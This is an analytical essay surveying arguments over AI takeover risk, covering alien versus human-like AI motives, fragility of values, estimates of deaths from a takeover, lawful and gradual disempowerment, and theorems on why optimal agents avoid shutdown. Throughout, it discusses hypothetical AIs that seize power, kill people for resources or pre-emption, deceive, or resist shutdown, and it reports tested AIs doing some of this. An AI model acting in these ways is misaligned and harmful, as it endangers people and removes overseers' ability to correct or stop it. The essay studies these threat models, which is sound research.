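Their argument that strange drives lead to takeover depends on the number of drives. If an AI has a huge mix of preferences, they say, at least one is probably open-ended, so the AI can never satisfy them all. However well things were going, it could always get slightly more of what it wanted by using a little more matter and energy.

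Carlsmith reviewed this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He calls an AI's motives human-like if they are built from human concepts, and alien if they depend on concepts that don't match ours. A machine that maximised paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would therefore have human-like motives, although no person has that goal.

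Carlsmith isn't sure that current methods produce alien motives. Natural selection couldn't have made early humans want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before developers train it to behave in any particular way, so it already has concepts of honesty and harm that its motives could be built from. It might understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks this early understanding makes the AI more likely to come to care about honesty itself than about some odd substitute. He also notes that AIs caught deceiving people or resisting shutdown had mostly done so to complete a task or serve some other goal that people could recognise. He complains that worried researchers treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is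 easy. Still, he finds it plausible that AI motives are quite strange beneath the surface and will remain so.

If they are, the AI still might not attempt a takeover. An AI could be alien without having many drives, for example if it cared only about some odd version of reward. And an open-ended drive gives an AI only some reason to take over. In terms of the earlier inequality, the drive might make success (S) worth slightly more to the AI than its best peaceful option (B), but the AI's inhibitions and the risk of failure could easily outweigh the difference. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are assuming that the AI is so dominant that takeover has almost no downside for it.

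His main reply is that developers need an AI that reliably refuses to take over, not one whose goals would be safe to maximise. He imagines two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the first AI is safe because it won't lie to gain power, the second may be just as safe, as long as schmonesty also rules out those lies. It wouldn't matter if the two concepts differed on whether one may lie to keep a birthday party secret.

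Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, which suggests they recognise cats in a somewhat alien way, but they can still be reliable on new photographs. Finding the most cat-like image possible is probably a harder test of a classifier's concept of a cat, because the search may end at an image that scores very highly for the wrong reasons. Carlsmith thinks refusing to take over is more like recognising cats than like searching for the most cat-like image. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

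The comparison is incomplete because a photograph can't search for ways to fool the classifier, whereas an AI with a long-term goal might search for a plan that its concept of honesty failed to exclude. The AI might also hide its real motives during testing. Carlsmith raises both problems himself, and he accepts that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He concludes that strange motives could turn out to be safe, but that relying on them in AIs smarter than people "seems extremely dangerous". If developers have to try it with early systems, he thinks they should use those systems to find a better method as quickly as possible.

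### Small differences

An older argument for pessimism doesn't require the AI to have strange drives. Yudkowsky has claimed that human value is fragile, in that losing just one part of it could make the future worthless. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's examples in *An even deeper atheism*. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If the missing value were contact with reality, the AI might put people into machines that fed them pleasant illusions. If the missing value were consciousness, it might fill the universe with apparently flourishing beings who felt nothing. Yudkowsky has also suggested that even small changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy most of the value.

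The usual explanation is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Two measures can give similar scores to familiar outcomes but different scores to extreme ones. An agent with modest powers chooses among familiar outcomes, so it does fairly well on both measures. A much more powerful agent can search a far larger range for the outcome that scores highest on its own measure, and the two measures may be unrelated for outcomes that extreme.

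How bad this is depends on what kind of mistake the AI makes. In an invented example, an AI divides 100 units of resources between happiness (h) and variety (v), and people value the result at √(hv), so they want some of each. The best division is 50 units of each, which is worth 50. The table shows what happens if the AI maximises other measures.

| What the AI maximises | Happiness | Variety | Value to people |
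|---|---|---|---|
| √(hv), the correct measure | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| h, with variety left out | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| h^0.55 × v^0.45, with the weights slightly wrong | 55 | 45 | 49.7 |
| 0.51h + 0.49v, which adds instead of multiplying | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out variety destroys all the value, while getting the weights slightly wrong loses less than 1% of it. The measure that adds happiness and variety is the most worrying because the mistake is hard to notice. For any division between 45–55 and 55–45, it differs from the correct measure by less than half a point. An AI trained only on such cases would seem to have learned human values almost perfectly, but once it was free to choose any division, it would put everything into happiness.

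In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research project AI Impacts, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are all of the "left out" kind. She remarks that one could call human faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. But a program that has learned from many photographs hardly ever produces a face without one. Grace thinks AIs might act on our values better than we do if they learned them as well as they have learned faces. She says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be a disaster. It is hard to see why an AI would ruin the future by valuing satisfaction a tiny bit more, relative to joy, than it should.

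Grace also points out that human values vary. People would probably still disagree after thinking for as long as they liked, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future it controlled would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other people. A wider range of values is tolerable as long as incentives stop those who hold them from doing harm, as they do with many bad people, though Grace expects this range to be smaller for very capable AIs. So a case for takeover has to show that nobody can get an AI's values close enough to human values, not just that nobody can align it perfectly, and it isn't known how close is close enough. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share our values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

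Her argument about faces is good evidence that AIs can learn complicated things without leaving out important parts, but weaker evidence about what happens under strong optimisation. The programs she describes produce typical faces, and nobody asks them to search all possible images for the one with the highest score. The measure that adds would also do well if we tested it only on typical cases.

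Yudkowsky now relies less on the case of an AI whose values narrowly miss ours. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the 2025 book discusses fragility little because current technology is too poor to get an AI's values that close. He expects an AI to get parts of human values roughly right on its training data, but he expects the best outcome by the AI's own measure to be far from what people hoped for. We would need to know how learned values behave far from the training data to settle the matter. Carlsmith says that defenders of fragility still have to explain when and why an outcome's score by the AI's values would diverge from its score by human values.

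### How much misalignment a takeover needs

Fragility concerns what an AI would do with the future once it had control. The decision to take control is a separate matter, and Thorstad argues that slight misalignment isn't enough to explain it. He suggests two kinds of misalignment that might explain it. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI considers some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, the AI values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowerment.

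We can put both into one formula. Let D be how bad the AI considers human disempowerment, g the value it puts on each unit of what it wants, and N the number of extra units that a takeover would bring. Ignoring risk and inhibitions, the AI gains from a takeover if

gN > D

Underweighting makes D too small, and swamping makes gN too large. An AI could therefore be dangerous because of swamping alone, even if it judged correctly how bad human disempowerment is.

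The formula also shows that a slight misalignment can grow into a serious one. Suppose Thorstad's AI, which slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, counts human disempowerment as a loss of a million points and adds an unwarranted millionth of a point for each cup. It would take a trillion extra cups to outweigh the loss. A system that runs a café couldn't get people to drink that many, but an AI powerful enough to reorganise the world perhaps could, and it would have a reason to try if the last cup counted as much as the first. If each extra cup counted for less than the one before, the total might never come near a million points. Whether a small error stays small therefore depends partly on whether the AI's desires level off.

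Thorstad doubts that training will produce misalignment of either kind. The standard examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. The more frightening examples are imaginary, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

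He is right that none of these cases comes close to the misalignment that a takeover would need. But asking a chatbot about Russell's story mainly tests whether it understands what people want, and Dung shows that an AI could give excellent answers about ethics without being motivated by them. A better test is an experiment in which harmful behaviour would help the model reach a goal. The lack of a catastrophic example is also less reassuring than it sounds, because swamping depends on how much an AI can achieve, and the systems in these examples could achieve very little.

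### Human goals and great power

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI models have more human motives than the classic argument suggests. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that models acquire a vast range of "humanlike motivations" from human writing during pre-training, the first stage of training. Later training probably selects one or more of the resulting personas. Such an AI wouldn't necessarily reason from a single final goal to the conclusion that it should seek power.

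In the same year, Anthropic published a fuller account of this idea, the persona selection model. It compares a language model to an author, who has to understand the psychology of the characters in a story, and treats the assistant that people talk to as one of those characters. This leaves open whether AI is alien, because the account distinguishes the character from the computer system that produces it, and that system may or may not be human-like.

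Amodei thinks an AI with human-like motives could still be dangerous. He imagines a model that decides to exterminate humanity because people eat animals and have driven species to extinction, which starts from a concern for animals that many people share. Another model might conclude that it is in a video game and that it wins by eliminating the other players. Others might develop personalities that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. He notes that none of these is exactly power-seeking. In each case, the AI becomes destructive without first concluding that power is useful for its goals, so a rebuttal of instrumental convergence wouldn't rule these cases out.

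Good human values don't remove the incentive to take over, either. Carlsmith argues that the classic argument applies with about the same force to an AI whose long-term goals are exactly right. If such an AI could take over easily, without doing anything it objected to, it would probably prefer the future it could create to the one that quarrelling and fallible humans would create. It might leave people in charge if that worked just as well, but Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely.

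An AI could care a great deal about people's welfare and very little about whether they governed themselves. It might then take control for their own good, as a paternalistic ruler might. This case is an exception to the serious-misalignment premise. To attempt a takeover, the AI needs a lasting goal that control would serve, and it must have no strong enough objection to taking control.

If tiny differences in values are fatal, other people may be as dangerous as AIs. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith follows the argument for fragility to this conclusion. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life in a machine that produced pleasant illusions, and by Yudkowsky's standard their values would make the future worthless. Human moralities mostly agree about everyday cases, such as stealing from the poor, partly because people developed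 them to fit those cases. Taken to extremes, they lead to completely different worlds. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Someone who took fragility seriously enough couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, whose values might have changed slightly after reading a book.

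Carlsmith doesn't accept this view, and neither does Yudkowsky. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do much better with control of the future than a paperclip maximiser would. He uses the extreme view to challenge the argument. If human values can differ without disaster, then slight differences aren't always fatal, and defenders of fragility have to say what makes AIs worse. Carlsmith gives the obvious answer in his review of the book, which is that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another. But then the argument depends on how different an AI's values are, not just on whether they are exactly right.

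It isn't obvious that a takeover by an AI would be worse than one by a person who used obedient AIs to seize power. People often fall short of their own moral standards, and both evolution and everyday life have rewarded selfishness that nobody noticed. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can watch it far more closely than anyone watches a child. Current models are mostly patient and polite. But a future AI might have spent most of its training on automated tasks that rewarded only success, so we can't assume it would be equally nice.

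We should compare the AIs and people who would take over, and they may differ from the average AI and the average person. Suppose we score how good the world would be under different rulers. Of 100 possible AIs, 90 would score 80 and 10 with alien goals would score 0, for an average of 72. Of 100 people, 95 would score 60 and 5 ruthless ones would score 20, for an average of 58. If only the worst of each group would seize power, the AI ruler would score 0 and the human ruler 20, so we should prefer the human. But training might give an AI kind values yet fail to make it obedient, and it might seize power for that reason. If the AIs that seized power were a fair sample of all 100, they would still average 72, and we should prefer the AI.

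Whether a misaligned AI must want something non-human depends on whether the failure that leads it to take over is also a failure in what it values. If alignment is difficult in general, the two failures probably occur together. A human ruler would probably value things such as friendship and pleasure, but might also be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with alien goals has no particular reason to be either vengeful or sadistic.

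### Whether it matters that the goal is non-human

An AI doesn't need a non-human goal to attempt a takeover. Strange drives may make an attempt more likely, but mainly because people would find it harder to predict when the AI's inhibitions would fail. An AI with familiar goals and weak inhibitions could be more dangerous than one that had bizarre goals but always refused to take power.

The result can also be bad if an AI's goals are human ones. Carlsmith points out in *Being nicer than Clippy* that utilitarianism would in theory call for killing everyone, given enough power, because the atoms in human bodies could produce more pleasure in some other arrangement. He thinks most people avoid such conclusions because of a kind of niceness, which gives some weight to what others want even when their goals are different. Yudkowsky agrees that people have this trait but expects AIs to lack it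 by default, since he thinks it is peculiar to humans or at least to evolved creatures. If he is right, AIs would be dangerous without this restraint, whether or not their goals were strange.

Non-human goals matter most for the claim that the future would contain almost nothing of value. Carlsmith separates this claim from the worry that AIs will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. A person with ordinary ambitions could do all of those things and still leave a world with some happiness and friendship in it, whereas an AI that filled the universe with paperclips would not. Pessimists who expect a worthless future must assume that the AI's values are alien or human value is fragile, and also that the AI would pursue its goal almost without limit. Those who fear only that people will die or permanently lose control need neither assumption.

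## Analysis of harm: force, side effects and peaceful takeover

An AI with enough power could harm people in at least four ways, which rely on different premises. It might kill them to win control, or kill them later because they could still threaten it. They might die because it used up the land, energy or materials they depend on. Or it might gain control lawfully, without attacking anyone, and leave people with no say over their future.

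### What each route needs

A case for takeover by killing must assume the weak-inhibition premise in its strongest form, because the AI has to be willing to kill, not just to lie or steal. It must also assume that violence would give the AI a better chance of success than a quieter plan. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says he thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to get a high chance of success without killing. Failed attempts before a successful takeover could also kill many people.

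In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt added that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI slowly building up power might provoke a stronger response if it killed people early. A critic replied that coup leaders avoid massacres because they want a population to rule, which an AI would not need. Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries whose wealth comes from minerals don't need many citizens either.

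The argument that an AI would kill people to remove a threat assumes that the AI already has the upper hand, that people could still do it serious damage, and that they would be harder to guard than to kill.

People would die as a side effect only if the AI had nearly complete control, plans large enough to ruin the Earth, and almost no concern for the people living there. These deaths need not be a means to anything, so an AI with a firm rule against deliberately killing people could still cause them if it had no objection to letting people die.

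A case for lawful AI takeover doesn't need the weak-inhibition premise. It doesn't need the no-better-alternative premise either, because the AI takes the peaceful course. But it must assume that the AI has a lawful way to gain control that people can't later take back, and it needs a separate argument that the result would be bad.

### Resources and pre-emption

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the usual reasons to expect that an AI would kill people. He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can achieve more of its goals with more resources. Living things contain usable energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use that energy to develop faster and launch its space probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that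 the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

Soares argues that an AI seeking energy could destroy life on Earth even though the sun holds far more energy than the biosphere. If the AI surrounded the sun with collectors or took it apart, the Earth would freeze. The AI could also use both sources. If it cares only about energy, it has a reason to use the biosphere as long as this yields more energy than it takes to collect.

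Soares also argues that a superintelligence might kill people to pre-empt a rival. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real danger to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring everyone closely enough to keep any secret project from succeeding.

A participant in the discussion disputed this, arguing that even several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. If so, pre-emption is a reason to kill people mainly for an AI that can kill everyone but cannot yet guard them. An AI might pass through that stage quickly, but it could kill a great many people during it.

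Soares doesn't expect trade to protect people for long either, because an AI that could rearrange matter well enough could turn a human trading partner into a better one. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Horses that are no longer economically useful survive because some people like having them around. Soares accepts that an AI with the same attitude toward people wouldn't kill them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

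### The cost of sparing people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares should quantify the argument. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. The main drawback of keeping the Earth habitable is slightly slower industrial growth, and he guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

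Because keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources, a very weak preference about people could decide whether they live. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend much more on protecting nature or respecting gods they doubt exist. He finds it hard to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that made it. But an AI that slightly disliked people would have almost no reason not to kill them.

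Greenblatt makes a similar estimate. An AI could expand its industry until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding, keeping them alive even if the expansion boiled the oceans. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Preserving the Earth itself would take more, though probably still less than a billionth.

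He lists some exceptions. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay a serious loss. Several AIs racing one another might all feel unable to slow down, even if each would have preferred to spare people. And an AI might never get round to sparing people because it cared so little about doing so, just as people and organisations often fail to do easy things that they consider mildly worthwhile.

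A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a more basic problem, which is that a tiny fraction of an enormous fortune is still a lot. Suppose that an AI could reach N galaxies and that sparing people would cost it a fraction ε of them, or εN galaxies. If it values human survival as much as h galaxies, it spares people only if

h > εN

But if it is willing to spend a fraction c of whatever it owns on human survival, the condition is

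c > ε

If N is a billion and ε is a billionth, sparing people means giving up one galaxy. Two AIs could then both be said to care slightly about people and still treat us differently. An AI that would give up at most a million stars for us would let us die, because a galaxy contains around a hundred billion. An AI that would give up to a millionth of its resources for us would spare us, even if that took almost a thousand galaxies.

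The commenter thinks the first kind of caring is more natural for an AI. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that people often show the second kind. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill a planet of aliens for their resources when leaving them alone meant giving up so little. The critics doubted that AIs would be like people in this way. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Better estimates of how much an AI would give up wouldn't settle it, since on anyone's figures the amount is a tiny fraction of the total but huge in absolute terms.

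Soares replies differently, arguing that a weak preference about people would probably be distorted. He told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But such an AI might replace existing people with an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as sparing them. He notes that people who set out to preserve nature might well redesign it, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. Greenblatt expects something closer to respect for what existing beings want, and nobody who wants to live would choose to be replaced. He thinks this sort of concern has a fair chance of arising even if developers align their AIs only as far as is commercially useful.

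An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that the reward might come from aliens the AI meets later, or through "acausal trade", in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by predicting what each would do for the other. Soares allows that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he considers this exotic and thinks most versions of it would involve something people would ordinarily call death. Others in the discussion added that the aliens might prefer stored copies to living people. All of these possibilities are very speculative, and relying on them would be unwise.

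### How many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Most of the extinction risk, 15%, comes from industrial expansion. He reaches this figure by starting with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive and a 15–20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and saves people. He then raises the chance of survival a little because some AIs might not want to expand rapidly. He puts the risk of extinction from an AI that actively wants to kill people at only 4%, and the risk from the takeover itself at about 5% if the expansion doesn't kill everyone.

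He calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* "pretty low-effort notes", and he later became somewhat less optimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%. His earlier estimate was 25% for the deaths of a large fraction of humanity.

John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that such middling outcomes are unlikely. He expects that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and that either they would stop the AI before it had a decisive advantage or it would have to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids can hold deaths down for a while, but once they fail, deaths may rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly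 weigh losses measured in galaxies, because current AIs that defy people have often acted more like a delusional or malicious character.

Levin gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a few people survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. He says that an average of about 89% of people would die if there were a takeover. We get the same figure by leaving out the 63% and assuming that half of humanity dies in the intermediate cases: (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89. If that is how he reached it, he has counted every outcome with few deaths as one without a takeover, so his estimate is not evidence that bloodless takeovers are rare.

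His argument about resistance is stronger, but it assumes that people would see the danger while they could still act. An AI with enough control to put everyone in shelters might meet little resistance.

Some of the dispute is about what to count as death. Greenblatt says that an AI that scans people's brains and runs the copies on computers is killing them, unless they would accept this after thinking it over. Soares allows that humanity might get some small future, perhaps in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer, but says this matters little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe. One participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies. If a takeover wouldn't almost certainly kill everyone, he argued, people shouldn't say it would, just as climate activists shouldn't say that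 missing an emissions target will kill everybody. Soares answered that his essay addressed only an AI that is entirely indifferent to people.

The objection seems fair as a criticism of the slogan "everyone will die", but it doesn't make a takeover acceptable. Christiano thinks a chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%. He and Greenblatt also regard the loss of the long-run future as a disaster in itself. The catastrophic-result premise holds if a takeover would probably kill a great many people, or if humanity would permanently lose a good future.

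### Lawful and peaceful takeover

Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith's 2024 essay on power-seeking, distinguished takeovers by violence or crime from ones in which AIs lawfully earn nearly all the world's wealth. He thinks the peaceful kind would be much better and "not very bad" in itself. (His reasons for thinking that a violent takeover might not pay concern the economics of conflict and trade.)

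Barnett imagines silicon robots that behave exactly like people and feel happiness and pain as people do. If they lawfully came to own most of the world, he sees no more reason to object than if a group of humans had done so. Anyone who worries about a peaceful AI takeover should therefore be able to say how it differs morally from this one. He suggests that people welcome humanity's rise to power because they identify with humans, and that they could identify with all thinking beings instead. He concedes that a peaceful takeover could lead to a worthless future, for example if none of the AIs were conscious, but he thinks it more likely that they would be conscious and have a culture as rich as ours.

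The example shows that being made of silicon doesn't make a ruler bad. But it assumes that the robots are like us in every way that matters, and people who fear alien goals deny this about AIs. One participant agreed with Barnett about the rights of such robots but still thought that people had special duties as their creators. If an oracle said that certain babies would grow up to have enormous influence, we would be right to take unusual care in raising them.

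Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that a takeover could be catastrophic without being violent or unlawful. In his first example, AIs design an ideology that spreads so well that people willingly starve to support a growing robot economy. In his second, AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating factories. The oceans boil, and everyone dies except the politicians, whom the AIs protect.

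Barnett replied that it is hard to tell propaganda from honest persuasion in speculative cases, and that he would call boiling the oceans both violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo said that the AIs could use legal lobbying instead of bribes, and that we don't usually call it violence when coal companies contribute to floods by melting the ice caps.

Kokotajlo is right that "lawful" doesn't imply "harmless" or even "voluntary", because a law can allow some people to ruin others who never agreed to it. In his second example, people die as a side effect of legal actions. But the example also supports a narrower version of Barnett's claim, which is that a peaceful takeover would have far fewer victims if the AIs obeyed the law and everyone kept both their property and an effective veto over things like boiling the oceans.

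In another exchange with Barnett, Carlsmith separates how AIs get power from what they do with it. He defines an AI takeover as any outcome in which AIs not descended from human minds end up with most of the world's power, and he grants that some of these outcomes could be very good. He calls a takeover bad if the AIs seriously violate the norms by which people now cooperate, for example by breaking laws or using violence, or if the future ends up with very little value. AIs with strange goals could therefore be cooperative and law-abiding and still carry out a bad takeover. He said Barnett's comments had pushed him a little towards reserving the term "bad takeover" for uncooperative ones. Under that narrower definition, a lawful takeover wouldn't count as bad even if the resulting future had very little value.

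### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen in the economy, culture and states through small improvements in AI and existing incentives. People influence all three deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore people's interests completely. If AIs did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and votes and purchases might also count for less.

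The three areas could affect one another. Suppose a government starts collecting most of its taxes from companies run by AIs. It then has less to lose by neglecting schools and more to lose by regulating those companies. The companies can pay for media that present this as progress, and voters who might have objected may come to agree. Nobody has to plan this outcome, and each AI may be doing what its owner asked.

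The change would probably begin before AIs worked on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AIs, and only later with autonomous AIs.

This argument drops most of the premises of the classic one. No AI has to consider taking over, care about the distant future, or be willing to lie, steal or kill. No single AI needs a good chance of winning control, and none needs to be seriously misaligned with its owner. The argument does need the catastrophic-result premise, and it adds several others:

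- AIs replace people in nearly all the work that companies, culture and governments depend on.
- These institutions have served people largely because they needed them, and laws and customs aren't enough to replace that need.
- Competition makes it costly for any company or country to hold back, and they can't agree to hold back together.
- People can't recover their influence once they have lost it.

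The second of these premises is open to doubt. Pensioners and children do little paid work, yet they have influence or protection today, partly because of laws and other people's affection. If AIs really did what people wanted, people could also ask the AIs to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them stop it. A defender can answer that pensioners live among workers and voters who expect to grow old, and that AIs loyal to a few rich owners might give good advice only to those owners.

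An account of this kind must also explain why people would let it happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. A slow process gives people more time to notice it and use the power they still have. But each step might bring cheaper goods or better services, giving people a reason to accept it until their objections no longer counted for much.

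People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back, so handing work to AIs doesn't by itself mean losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis, therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Both could be true while people remained numerous and prosperous, and even while parliaments and elections continued as before.

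They might not stay prosperous, though. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people lose their jobs to AIs and can no longer afford necessities. That would depend on who owned the AIs and whether governments still taxed them for everyone's benefit. People with a secure income could escape poverty without regaining control, and anyone who values self-government only because it protects people's welfare might not consider that a catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a related view, that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AIs. But people who couldn't remove their rulers would have no way to protect their income if the institutions paying it stopped.

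## Theorems: what has been proved about seeking power

Bostrom's thesis is that power would help with "a wide range" of goals, but he doesn't explain how to count goals. Several researchers have tried to make the claim exact enough to prove. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), shows that in many environments, for most of the goals an agent could have, it would do best to stay switched on and keep its options open. "Most" has a technical meaning here, and much of the disagreement is over what "most" in that sense tells us about real AI systems.

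### States, rewards and power

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, which are simple models of decisions over time. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which along with the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a reward, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. If γ is near 0, the agent cares about little beyond the next step, and if it is near 1, the agent is very patient.

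In a simplified version of an example in the paper, a robot in a hallway has three choices. It can shut down permanently, enter the left room at A, or enter the right room at C. The left room has two places, A and B, and the right room has three, C, D and E. Inside a room, the robot can stay where it is or move to any other place in that room in one step, but it can't return to the hallway.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

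Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step.

If the robot shuts down, it collects the same reward R forever, so V* is R + γR + γ²R + …, or R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The power of the shutdown state is therefore the average reward for being shut down. In a room, the robot can go to the best place and stay there, so its power is the average of the highest reward in the room. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the results are as follows.

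| Where the robot is | Places it can choose among | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 1/2 |
| Left room | 2 | 2/3 |
| Right room | 3 | 3/4 |

The robot has more power in the right room because the best of three random numbers tends to be higher than the best of two. Nobody else appears in the model, so power here doesn't mean power over other people.

### Shuffling the rewards

These averages depend on which reward functions we consider likely. If we were sure that the robot was rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by considering every shuffling of a reward function, meaning every way of assigning the same numbers to the states. Going right beats going left "for most reward functions" if, whatever reward function we start with, at least as many of its shufflings favour right as favour left.

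In the example, the robot can end up in six places, counting shutdown. The rewards 1 to 6 can be assigned to these places, one each, in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. A patient robot always heads for the place with reward 6, which is shutdown in 120 assignments, in the left room in 240, and in the right room in 360. Going right is therefore best in half of the assignments, and avoiding shutdown is best in five-sixths.

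The proof pairs shufflings by swapping the rewards of A and C, and those of B and D. The swap moves a 6 in the left room to the right room, so each of the 240 shufflings that favour left has a partner that favours right. The 120 shufflings with the 6 at E also favour right, and these have no partner that favours left. The same pairing works for any other set of rewards, because the right room contains a copy of the left room plus E.

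The right room's advantage depends on how much the robot cares about later rewards. A robot that cared only about the next step would compare three rewards, those at shutdown, A and C, and each would be the highest in 240 shufflings. The extra places in the right room wouldn't count, because they are more than one step away.

For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the theorem covers many more environments, because it only requires one choice to lead to a larger set of possible long-run outcomes than another. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

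The original theorem guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the shufflings. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise this to at least three-quarters for the original paper's toy environment. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately best for Pac-Man.

### From staying on to taking resources

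Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. In their discussion, they conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They present this as an extrapolation and admit they don't formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power would disempower others.

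Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already built a model that includes resources. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources among them to maximize total value. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to if the resources would yield more value elsewhere. This is closer to the danger Bostrom describes, but to apply it to people we have to assume that the agent doesn't care what happens where they live, which is most of the serious-misalignment premise.

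### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish catastrophic goal pursuit, the strongest of the three claims he distinguishes. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it had started. In the theorem, power means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted only to save the whales would seek it too.

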